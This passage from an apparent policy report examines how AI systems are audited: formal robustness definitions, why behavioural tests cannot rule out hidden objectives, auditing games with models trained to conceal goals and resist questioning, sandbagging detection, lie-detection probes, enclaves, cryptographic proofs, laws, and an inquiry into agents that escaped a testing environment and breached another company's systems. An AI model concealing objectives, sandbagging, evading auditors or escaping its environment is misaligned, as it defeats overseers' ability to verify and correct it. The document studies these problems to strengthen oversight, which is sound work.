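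Pedro D'Argenio, Sebastian Biewer, Holger Hermanns and colleagues later turned the lesson into a formal definition, as part of their work on what they call software doping. They reason that a small departure from the standard test should change a system's behaviour only slightly. Let i be a standard test input, i′ another input, and S(i) and S(i′) the system's responses. The system is "robustly clean" if

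d_in(i, i′) ≤ κ_in implies d_out(S(i), S(i′)) ≤ κ_out.

Here d_in measures how far apart two inputs are, d_out measures how far apart two responses are, and κ_in and κ_out are the limits on acceptable variation. For a car, the parties might agree that if the driver stays within 10 km/h of the laboratory speed at every moment, emissions may differ from the laboratory result by at most 80 milligrams per kilometre. The tester then drives slightly altered cycles and looks for a jump in emissions. Nobody needs to know what the software does, and the manufacturer can't object that the conditions were extreme.

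For the payment agent, the standard input could be the $14,000 invoice from a published test. The auditor would change the supplier's name, the date and the bookkeeper's phrasing, and raise the amount to $14,300. Because the agent's behaviour varies between runs, the auditor would compare violation rates over many runs. If the agent always waits for approval on the published invoice but fails to wait in 8% of runs on the altered ones, it has probably learned something specific to the test.

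The definition is harder to apply to language than to driving. Changing "approved" to "not approved" adds only one word but should completely change what the agent does, so the distance between two messages has to depend on what they mean for the rule. The auditor and the company would have to agree in advance on which changes are irrelevant. An agent can also be robustly clean and still break the rule. For example, an agent that skips approval in 8% of runs on every invoice would show no jump in behaviour between similar invoices.

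## What behaviour alone cannot establish, and what further access adds

Suppose an auditor runs the same 3,000 trials on two payment agents, and both wait for approval every time. Agent A would wait in any situation, but Agent B pays one supplier without waiting for approval, and none of the trials included an invoice from that supplier. The two test records are identical, so the auditor cannot use them to tell which agent is which.

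### The argument from identical behaviour

The example generalises as follows:

1. Any audit observes a finite number of trajectories under a limited set of test conditions.
2. For any system that behaves well under those conditions, there could be another that behaves identically under them and badly elsewhere.
3. An auditor who has only the test record has the same evidence about both systems.
4. The record therefore can't prove any claim that is true of one system and false of the other.

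Behavioural testing alone cannot establish that a system has no hidden objective, which is a goal it pursues in at least some situations without revealing it, such as steering money to one supplier. As Seth and Sankarapu (2026) point out in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, a model that conceals such a goal during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had it.

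The argument depends mostly on the second premise. It is plainly true of ordinary software, where one extra line of code can create an exception for a single supplier. Training can create the same kind of exception in a language model, and a model that can recognise tests could comply only when it is being tested.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, puts a number on the problem. Call the situations in which the system misbehaves its triggers. Let ε be the share of tests that contain a trigger, δ the share of real sessions that do, and L the difference in violation rate between sessions with and without one. If an auditor draws m tests at random, then in the worst case any estimate of the violation rate in real use has an average error of at least

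(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

Suppose agent B's favoured supplier sends 10% of real invoices but appears in only one test in 100,000, and the agent always skips approval for that supplier. After 3,000 tests the minimum error is 2.4 percentage points, and another 3,000 tests would hardly reduce it. The auditor would need about 300,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing that supplier at least once.

The theorem assumes that the auditor can't sample real use. A random sample of real invoices from the company's logs would expose agent B almost immediately. If the auditor can choose each test freely, the proven error in this example also falls to less than a thousandth of a percentage point. Srivastava proves a large error for that kind of auditor only by assuming a cryptographic trigger. For instance, agent B might skip approval only when the invoice number contains a code that nobody can generate without a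 secret key. No feasible amount of testing would find the code, but someone would have to build such a trigger deliberately.

### Which claims survive

Seth and Sankarapu sort safety claims by the evidence they need. The table applies their classification to the payment agent.

| Type of claim | Example | Is behavioural evidence enough? | Is evidence from inside the model needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
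| Limits on bias or on failures under changed conditions | Approval delays differ by at most an hour between large and small suppliers | Yes | No |
| Presence of a capability | The agent can split an invoice into smaller transfers | Yes | No |
| Absence of a hidden objective | The agent has no secret goal of favouring a supplier | No | Yes |
| Absence of deception | The agent never deliberately misreports what it did | No | Yes |

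Behaviour can support a claim about the violation rate under stated conditions. The claim "The agent skips approval in at most 0.1% of sessions like those sampled" covers only such sessions, so the possibility of an agent B doesn't affect it. The measured rate stops being informative if real use changes, for example when the favoured supplier becomes a customer's main one.

Every safety test is finite, including the tests used to certify aircraft. Seth and Sankarapu argue that this matters less for aircraft and medical devices, because engineers understand comparatively well how they fail, and physics or chemistry limits the conditions they can encounter. Nobody has similar knowledge of advanced AI models.

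Evidence that falls short of proof can still change an auditor's estimate of how likely a hidden objective is. Suppose an auditor thinks that one in 100 agents like the one under audit has a hidden objective, and that the audit would expose 60% of those that do. A clean audit then lowers the probability from 1% to 0.4%. The 60% figure has to come from tests on systems known to have hidden objectives, because the auditor can't get it from the agent under audit.

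### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu argue that laws and standards increasingly call for evidence about properties such as hidden objectives, which behavioural tests can't verify. They call this mismatch the audit gap and measure it on a five-step scale of access: behaviour, documents, partial access to internals, full access to internals, and evaluation embedded in the state. For each law or standard, the gap is the distance between the access implicitly needed for the evidence it accepts and the access independent evaluators routinely get.

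They coded 21 instruments and discuss seven in detail. All seven have a gap. Singapore's testing framework comes closest to having none, because much of it covers claims that behavioural tests can settle. They consider the gap in California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, impossible to close with the tools evaluators now use at scale.

Seth and Sankarapu make a convincing case for a general mismatch, but their individual ratings are less convincing. Their table lists the same assumed access for California's SB 53 and the relevant part of the EU AI Act, yet it rates the gap as more severe for SB 53. They acknowledge that the coding is partly a matter of judgement, and they checked only four of the 21 instruments against the primary legal text.

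They also concede that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations, is too immature to close the gap alone. One popular tool, the sparse autoencoder, splits a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. On practical tasks it has often done worse than a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the same activity. But a probe can mislead, because it may pick up a pattern that accompanies good behaviour without causing it.

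They propose combining three kinds of evidence. A probe would predict the behaviour, an experiment would alter the model's internal activity to see whether the behaviour changed, and a comparison would show whether the pattern appeared during safety training. If this combination proves unreliable, they want regulators to make narrower demands. So where they classify internal evidence as "needed", they mean only that behavioural evidence isn't enough.

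In principle, the argument from identical behaviour does not apply to an auditor with complete access, because a model's weights determine how it responds to every possible input. In practice, nobody can work out all those responses from billions of numbers. Auditors instead take a limited set of internal measurements, and two models could match on all of them and still differ elsewhere.

### Auditing games

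An auditing game tests auditors by having one group train a model with a secret flaw that others then try to find. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the programs that score replies during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that access to the weights and training data led to success, while the team limited to the programming interface failed. This is good evidence that deeper access helped, but it doesn't show which part of that access mattered. Only one team lacked it, and some of the training documents described the biases outright,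 so anyone who could search the documents could find the answer directly. Seth and Sankarapu credit interpretability tools with the result, but the comparison doesn't establish that.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B in three stages:

1. They trained it on invented documents describing 52 biases, such as a preference for replies that recommend films or use needless decimal places.
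2. They trained it to prefer replies that exploited the biases.
3. They trained it to resist questions about its objective.

Before the last stage, an automated interrogator often got the model to describe its objective. Afterwards, the model almost never revealed it, even when the interrogator already knew the secret. Marks and colleagues had earlier had their model continue a text about an assistant's strange behaviour, and 11.4% of samples contained information about the biases. The same method essentially failed on the replica. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reports that questioning the replica with a simple set of prompts also produced no admissions.

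Looking inside the replica gave a partial clue. One feature was active whenever the model exploited a bias and when it read the documents describing the biases, but it also responded to chemistry and other technical text. The researchers didn't run a new game, so they don't know whether an auditor would have recognised the feature's significance.

The replica's odd habits were visible in ordinary replies, so an auditor testing the rule "never recommend a film unless the user asks" could have found violations from those replies alone. But black-box questioning failed to reveal the common objective behind the habits, and knowing that objective matters for predicting what the model will do in situations that no rule covers.

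*AuditBench* repeats the exercise on a larger scale, with 56 models and 14 hidden behaviours. An investigating agent, run on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which used another model to generate many passages of plain text for the tested model to continue outside the usual chat format.

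Tools that read or altered the models' internals did worse than the best black-box tools. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models with stronger training against confession. In one hidden behaviour, which resembled agent B's, the model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. No internal tool helped the auditing agent find it. One black-box tool had the model write the user's side of the conversation. The invented users claimed to work at Anthropic, which exposed the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs on the versions with weaker concealment training.

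These results suggest that more access doesn't always give a better audit. They don't show that an ordinary test account is enough, because the best tools need control over the raw text the model receives, which most products don't offer. The investigating agent was also a fairly small model that often used its tools badly, so a better investigator might get more from the internal readings.

Deeper access can also produce false alarms. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, asked auditors which of five models were concealing their abilities. With tools for reading internals, the auditors classified only one model correctly and wrongly flagged all three that were not concealing anything. When the auditors could also train the models, they classified two correctly.

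Games of this kind can provide a detection rate for the earlier calculation, but that rate depends heavily on how the flaw got into the model. On the hardest models in *AuditBench*, average success across tools was 22.2%. If an audit detected hidden objectives at that rate, a clean result would lower the probability of a hidden objective from 1% to only about 0.8%. Nobody knows which artificial models best resemble a commercial system with an accidental hidden objective.

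### Access, data and computing power

Auditors can also ask for more queries or more computing power. Goyal and colleagues measured how far these can replace access to a model's internals. For each of three audit tasks, they trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as the auditor, and varied how much of the target model each probe could access, its number of queries, and its number of parameters.

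| | Measuring a fairness gap | Detecting a swapped response | Detecting lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How far apart are the average predictions for two groups? | Did the developer report the model's response to a different input? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
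| Size of probe | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |

A fairness gap is the difference between two averages of a model's outputs, so the outputs already contain the information an auditor needs to estimate it. More data and computing power reduced the error in these estimates more than access to internals did. A larger probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 once the probe was moderately large. Access to internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

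The swapped-response task gave the opposite result. Goyal and colleagues scored probes on how well they separated manipulated responses from honest ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Probes given only the model's yes/no predictions stayed at about 0.5, regardless of their size or number of queries. Access to the raw score behind each prediction added 0.08 on average. Access to the hidden layer (a stage of the model's internal computation) closest to the output added 0.06, the layer closest to the input added 0.05, and the middle layer added almost nothing. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, mainly when the probe had access to internals.

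For lies, most of the improvement came from access to one hidden layer. The layer closest to the output added 0.13 to the score on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. More transcripts partly made up for missing access. Going from 100 transcripts to 3,000 added about 0.17 without hidden layers, but only 0.06 with them. The score was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layer, slightly below the 0.92 reached with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. Using 3,000 transcripts and a hidden layer together gave 0.98. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

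The trade-off also varied between models. Probes using only the reply text scored 0.78 on Mistral's model and 0.91 on Google's Gemma. On Mistral's model, enough data could make up for the missing layers. A regulator that based an access requirement on one model could therefore require too much or too little access to another.

With full access and the most data, the lie detectors' average score fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training to 0.67 on other kinds. On one kind, in which a model picks a different answer under pressure, probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. More training data usually made these scores slightly worse. Hidden instructions had told the models to lie in the training examples, so the probes may have learned to recognise signs of the instruction rather than of lying. Seth and Sankarapu base part of their case for internal evidence on other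 research in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive replies. The lower scores on unfamiliar lies are a reason to doubt that such figures will hold for deception that nobody anticipated.

A violation rate, like a fairness gap, is an average over observable behaviour, so an auditor of the payment rule would probably gain more from extra sessions than from access to the model's internals. But the classifiers in the first two tasks had only five input features, and none of the tasks involved long trajectories. Many of the reported trade-offs also use the best of 64 runs, which overstates the performance a typical auditor could expect. Goyal and colleagues recommend that regulators specify access, data and computing power together for each kind of audit. Their results are stronger evidence for this general approach than for any particular requirement.

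### Minimum access and sufficient access

Cen and Alur call black-box access the necessary minimum because an auditor can't determine from training records how a system behaves. The same data and procedure can produce many different models, depending on details such as the starting weights. Knowing a system's objectives isn't enough either. Around 2017, one of the objectives behind Facebook's news feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. An auditor who saw this might have asked whether the feed would promote posts that made people angry, but could only have found out by observing the finished system.

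Casper and colleagues accept that black-box tests can reveal real failures, but argue that such tests can't show that failures are absent and are an inefficient way to look for them. With the weights, an auditor can calculate which small change to an input would make a failure more likely, instead of searching by trial and error. They can also train the model a little further to see whether a supposedly removed ability returns. To test for political flattery, Casper and colleagues suggest checking whether a classifier can predict from the model's internal activity if a user is conservative or liberal. If it can't, that is stronger evidence against flattery than a set of conversations in which none appears.

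Both papers treat access to the trained model as essential and training records as useful context, but they disagree about how often auditors need more. Cen and Alur consider full access to the training process often unnecessary, partly because a standard audit can't be adapted to the details of every system. Casper and colleagues want internals and documents whenever an audit has to be thorough. Goyal and colleagues, who include Cen, studied three tasks. Their results favour Cen and Alur's position on measuring averages and Casper and colleagues' position on detecting manipulation.

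Cen and Alur also say that black-box results are guaranteed to be faithful to how a system behaves in practice. That claim is too strong, given the differences that Wang and colleagues found between programming interfaces and websites. It also assumes that the company returns the model's true response, which the probes limited to predictions couldn't verify.

### Secure enclaves

An auditor can sometimes use a model's internals without seeing them. A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, is an isolated area of a computer whose memory is encrypted, so even the computer's operating system can't read it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains how an outsider can check what is running inside. The processor computes a hash of the enclave's code and settings and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The signed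 report also includes a number the outsider has just supplied, so nobody can reuse an old report.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) uses this for safety tests:

1. The developer uploads an encrypted model, and the auditor uploads encrypted test questions and scoring code.
2. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall result.
3. It signs a statement linking the hashes of the model and the test to that result.
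4. If the company also serves the model from an enclave, each customer can receive evidence that the reply came from the model with that result.

This proves that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test. It would also reveal whether a provider had quietly switched to another model after the audit. It doesn't prove that the test was good, and a behavioural test run inside an enclave still can't distinguish between models that behave identically on it. The auditor's code has to examine the model's internals to establish more, as Seth and Sankarapu propose.

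Model size is the main practical limit. *Attestable Audits* tests a smaller, compressed version of a model and uses the result to approximate the full model's. This is risky for rare violations because compression can change a model's replies. *Attestable Audit* (2026), a separate proposal, runs the test on graphics processors with built-in enclaves, such as Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips. Open-source server software computes a hash of the secret weights, so outsiders can inspect that software but still have to trust the hardware. In May 2026, Seth and Sankarapu judged that auditors could already use enclaves to run probes on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They considered the overhead prohibitive for the full set of internal experiments on models with 405 billion or more.

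### Cryptographic proofs about a hidden model

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes how to apply this to a language model. The provider publishes a commitment, such as a hash, that identifies the model's weights. With each reply, the provider sends a proof that those weights produced the reply from the user's request. *NanoZK* (2026) builds the proof in pieces, one for each layer of the model. The provider publishes a hash of the result passed from each layer to the next, and the verifier accepts the reply only if every layer's proof is valid.

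A proof of this kind would solve the swapped-response problem without giving the auditor access to any internals. Like a signed enclave report, however, it would not show whether the committed model has a hidden objective.

Cryptographic proofs of inference can be slow to generate. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an existing system took 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, although checking the proof took only 2.4 seconds. At that speed, proving 3,000 single-reply sessions one after another would take about 13 days, and a payment agent may call its model many times per session. The paper's own method commits to a run in about 6 milliseconds. It is fast because it opens only the values along a path through the network, but this reveals the weights on that path.

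*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* describes a framework with constant proof size and checking time that can support DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. This makes checking easier for the auditor, but the provider still has to generate every proof.

In principle, a developer could also prove that a model resulted from a stated training procedure without publishing the data. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates the proving time for models with up to 13 billion parameters by timing the separate operations and adding up the results, so it doesn't demonstrate a complete proof for a large training run. Cen and Alur's point would still apply even with a complete proof, because knowing the training procedure isn't enough to determine how the finished model behaves.

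### Work on company premises

Auditors can also examine a model at the developer's offices, under supervision and with confidentiality agreements. Casper and colleagues compare this with the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs over 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities. Auditors on site can follow up an unexpected finding immediately, whereas an enclave runs only the code that both sides agreed on in advance. Casper and colleagues also describe remote audits in which the auditors develop tests on a mock model and the company then runs them on the real one.

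In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell, in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, called on-site work the preferred format but "currently unfeasible". By August 2026, three outside researchers had spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices, after OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues report that the investigation covered only seven questions agreed in advance, that the researchers couldn't query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report.

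On-site access guarantees little by itself, because the company decides which models, records and staff the auditors can reach. The public also has to trust the auditors' account, since nobody else can repeat their work. By contrast, anyone with the right software can check an enclave's signature or a cryptographic proof.

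## What the law lets auditors do, and what audits have looked like

When a company lets auditors in voluntarily, it sets the terms, as OpenAI did when it invited outside researchers to its offices. Legal powers can change this, but few suit an auditor who wants to test a system against one rule about conduct. AI laws differ in who may test a system, what access the tester gets, which rule the system has to meet, and what happens if it fails.

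| Regime and starting date | Who may test | Access | Rule | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (2 August 2026) | The EU's AI Office, or experts the Commission appoints | The model, through an API or other means, including source code | Duties such as assessing and reducing systemic risks | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; withdrawal of the model |
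| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (2 August 2026 in the 2024 text) | National market surveillance authorities | Documents, data sets and logs; source code as a last resort | Requirements on accuracy, human oversight, risk management and more | Fines on the same scale; withdrawal of the system |
| California's SB 53 (1 January 2026) | Nobody outside the company has a right to test | Published documents and reports to the state | The developer's own safety framework | Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
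| China's rules on generative AI (August 2023; test standard from 1 November 2025) | The company or a firm it hires, with checks by regulators | The service and samples of its training data | Bans on listed kinds of content | No public launch without the regulator's acceptance |

Researchers and journalists have no right of access under any of these regimes, but they can still use a product as customers do, or watch it in public, as Austin's school district watched Waymo's cars. Their main legal risk is breach of contract, because terms of service may ban automated accounts or attempts to provoke forbidden behaviour. NTIA's *AI system access for researchers and other third parties*, a 2024 review by a US government agency, lists breach of contract claims among the main risks to researchers. Some commenters on the review proposed a safe harbour that would protect research into AI risks from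 such claims. This would help an auditor who wants to run 3,000 sessions from test accounts, but it wouldn't give the auditor any logs.

### The EU AI Act

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, can evaluate a general-purpose model when the documents it has requested don't show whether the provider complies, or when it is investigating systemic risks. The Commission can demand access to the model and fine a provider that refuses.

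This power is strong, but it covers the model rather than the product customers use. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control (Apollo Research, 2026). The duties set no tolerated violation rate. A provider may be complying even if careful testing finds a problem, and may be in breach if it never tests, however well its model behaves.

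The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting these duties, also leaves the terms of outside testing open. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. They report that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time.

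For high-risk systems, national authorities have powers much closer to what a behavioural auditor needs. Article 74 gives them full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, as far as their task requires. They can obtain source code only if they need it to assess conformity and tests and checks based on the other material have proved insufficient. Under the EU's general market surveillance regulation, they can also acquire products under a cover identity, and the AI Act lets them do so remotely. An authority could therefore open an unannounced account, run its trials, and then request the provider's logs.

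Suppose the authority is auditing a bank's loan assistant that scores applicants. Article 15 requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, so the authority can test that figure. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the bank to keep the automatically generated logs they control for at least six months. If an investigation starts a year after a complaint, the logs of the relevant sessions may be gone.

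Probably none of this would apply to the payment agent. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing creditworthiness and screening job applicants, but not paying a company's invoices. Providing company doesn't by itself put a chatbot on the list either, although Article 50 separately requires providers to ensure that people know they are talking to an AI.

The starting date for high-risk systems has also been in doubt. The 2024 text set it at 2 August 2026 for most of them, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying it to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

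Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life after release. *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (2021), written about an early draft, distinguishes requirements on a provider's conduct from requirements on a system's technical properties. Monitoring after release is a requirement on conduct. An authority can confirm that a monitoring plan exists and that staff follow it, but it may not learn how often the system breaks a rule unless it also examines the data.

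### California's two approaches

SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report certain incidents to the state. The law doesn't require an independent audit. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), explains that because companies hold most of the expertise, the state trusts them to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies gain powers to verify their claims.

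The wording of the frameworks therefore matters a great deal to an auditor, who can test a promise like "We will not deploy a model that does X in more than one in 1,000 trials of type Y" but not one like "we will take appropriate measures." According to Singer and colleagues, California still has to decide, among other things, how much detail to require.

The duty to report critical safety incidents is narrow. Goyal and colleagues explain that it didn't apply when OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face's systems, because the law limits these incidents to matters such as death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The agents were in an evaluation when they began.

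California's chatbot laws prescribe conduct directly. SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, requires the three-hour reminder for minors and lets an injured person sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. An auditor using a test account could show that the reminder never appeared, but would struggle to show any injury.

Adam's Law, which Governor Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027, and most of its duties start on 1 July. The duties Eichen and Leong list are risk assessments before release, a published child safety policy, a crisis protocol and independent audits. Operators must also turn off a chatbot's lasting memory and push notifications by default for children. An outsider can test those settings and the law's two-hour daily limit from a child's account. But an auditor needs the company's documents to check whether the risk assessment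 was adequate, so an independent audit of the whole law can't rely on behavioural tests alone.

The new law also removes most of the argument over whether an operator "knew" a user's age. Operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections for minors. On a phone, the operating system will pass the user's age bracket to the app, and the law then treats the developer as knowing it. If an auditor sets up a phone for a 14-year-old, the operator therefore can't claim it didn't know the user's age.

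Websites are harder to test this way. Draft state regulations reject a typed birth date as proof of age and allow methods such as facial analysis, and an adult auditor could hardly pass as a child under those. But the operator must reasonably determine that someone is not a minor before withdrawing the protections, so an auditor who declines to prove their age should receive the child's version, or be shut out if the service excludes minors.

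### Who may call themselves an auditor

Other recent state laws focus on the auditors. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes measures enacted in 2026. The coalition is an advocacy group that helped shape several of them.

- Illinois's SB 315 requires developers of frontier models to have annual independent audits, and sets requirements for access, record-keeping and publication.
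- Virginia's HB 797 orders a study of how the state could license auditors, which may lead to a bill in early 2027.
- California's SB 813 asks a state agency to convene groups that will write standards for auditors. Its companion, AB 1405, creates a public register and prohibits anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit.

Registration could keep out firms that sell worthless certificates. Its effect on everyone else depends on how broadly the state interprets "audit". A school district that counts traffic violations is plainly not selling audits, but a university group that tests chatbots for a consumer organisation might reasonably wonder whether it has to register.

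A legal duty to commission audits doesn't guarantee useful ones. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, cites New York City's 2021 law on hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. CDT warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could do more to protect companies than people.

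### What China's pass marks show

China is unusual in setting numerical targets for companies. Its standard GB/T 45654-2025 sets basic security requirements for generative AI services and follows the approach of TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024. A company compiles a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering listed risks, such as discrimination and content the state forbids. It then draws at least 1,000 at random and checks the model's answers by hand, with keywords and with a classifier. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

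Two further tests concern refusals. The company draws at least 300 questions from a second bank, which holds questions the service should refuse, and the service must refuse at least 95% of them. The company also draws at least 300 from a third bank, which holds questions the service should answer, and the service may refuse no more than 5% of them. The last test prevents a service from passing by refusing everything. An audit of the payment rule needs a similar check that the agent does pay large invoices.

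With 1,000 questions, the 90% mark allows up to 100 bad answers. The table shows how often a service would pass one such check, assuming the questions are independent and every answer is graded correctly.

| True share of bad answers on the question bank | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 8% | 99% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 11% | 17% |
| 12% | 3% |

The test is therefore quite good at separating a service that fails on 8% of the questions from one that fails on 12%. But if a service passes with exactly 100 bad answers, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true failure rate is nearly 12%. A service that fails on 10% of questions has a roughly even chance of passing. For a pass to show that the rate is below 10%, with at most a 5% risk of a wrongful pass, the regulator would have to allow no more than 84 bad answers.

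A pass is also weak evidence about any one risk. If 50 of the 2,000 questions concern a particular kind of content, a sample of 1,000 will include about 25 of them. The service could get all 25 wrong and still pass with 75 other bad answers. The company also writes the question bank, so it can adjust the service to those questions, which would make the pass rate higher than in ordinary use.

A 10% failure rate may be defensible on questions chosen to be difficult, since few real users ask them, but it would be far too high for a rule against unapproved payments. The test also grades single answers, so it can't check a rule that applies across a whole trajectory.

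### Two audits of robots

Published audits under the AI Act are still mostly trials by researchers. An early one involved GARMI, a robot for assisting older people. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) reports that the auditors had meant to cover more of the system but limited the pilot to the vision module, because the developers' management of data and models hadn't produced enough records to audit the whole robot. The records were lacking even though ethicists had already studied the project at length. The auditors asked for an explicit demonstration that the module complied with data protection law, because it records patients' faces, gestures and body positions.

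*Auditing a Robotic System for the AI Act* (Lucaj, Bok and van der Smagt, 2026) turns the Act's duties on risk management, human oversight and monitoring after release into specific audit criteria for robots that clean hospital ventilation systems. The robots learned to control their movements through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward. Lucaj and colleagues also had to deal with the EU's Machinery Regulation, rules specific to the setting, and several parties that share responsibility for the robot.

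They conclude that existing audit methods, designed mainly for software, are insufficient for such robots. A robot that complies in simulation may behave differently in a real duct, so simulation results don't guarantee safety on site. Auditing helped most when it began early in development, which is impossible for an auditor who is given a finished product.

### The terms of the Hugging Face investigation

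METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an unusually full account of what an outside team could and couldn't do inside a company. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July 2026 and published its findings on 26 August.

| Term | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| People and time | Three researchers, for six days over three visits |
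| Scope | Seven agreed questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request |
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model involved, which OpenAI said was also closed to its own researchers |
| Records | About 1,300 transcripts and an archive of the agents' messages, with no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure |
| Staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Publication | Freedom to describe the scope and terms; OpenAI could redact any other non-public information |
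| Payment | No fee, but free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 |

The agreement excluded questions about how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work. The team could therefore learn a lot about what the agents had done but could not establish whether they would do it again.

Access improved because the investigators documented its limits. They had planned a single two-day visit, and at first worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they noted the gaps in draft reports, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler and broader search. The team then drew 100 messages at random from the archive and tried to find the transcript each came from. Based on this sample, METR estimates that the agents in its transcripts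 were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. OpenAI supplied both the archive and the transcripts used in this check.

The transcripts included start and end times but no times for individual actions. The team reconstructed approximate times and checked its method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls. The approximate times were adequate for working out a rough sequence of events, but they might not be for deciding whether an approval came a few seconds before or after a payment.

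Most transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the team relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. METR says these agents made errors that took some time to notice, and that it can't rule out deliberate deception. Using a model from another developer would have reduced this risk, if OpenAI had been willing to let the transcripts leave its systems.

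METR also acknowledges that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators influenced its judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. A legal right of entry would remove much of the pressure to keep companies' goodwill.

### Evaluators inside companies

In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies called for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that they are needed because outside tests often cover only the finished model shortly before release, while some serious risks arise earlier, when the company uses the model internally. Many risks also depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use, and no test of a public product would reveal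 gaps in those procedures.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, recommends continuous assessments and detailed public reports at least quarterly. The assessments would begin with the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, and the models' alignment.

More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September. It asks that:

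1. evaluators have full editorial control, no other significant business with the company, and no payment that depends on their findings
2. companies admit several evaluation organisations with different expertise and let them disagree publicly
3. evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms, subject only to time-limited redactions for purposes such as security and privacy
4. companies don't retaliate, and funding continues after an unflattering result
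5. evaluators get the same access as the company's own senior risk staff, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

The Hugging Face investigation met some of these conditions, since METR took no fee and published its terms. It fell short on redaction because OpenAI could remove any non-public information. It also fell short on access because the team had to request data that OpenAI's own staff could retrieve. Several signatories run evaluation organisations that would benefit from more embedded work, but the conditions would restrict those organisations as well as the companies.

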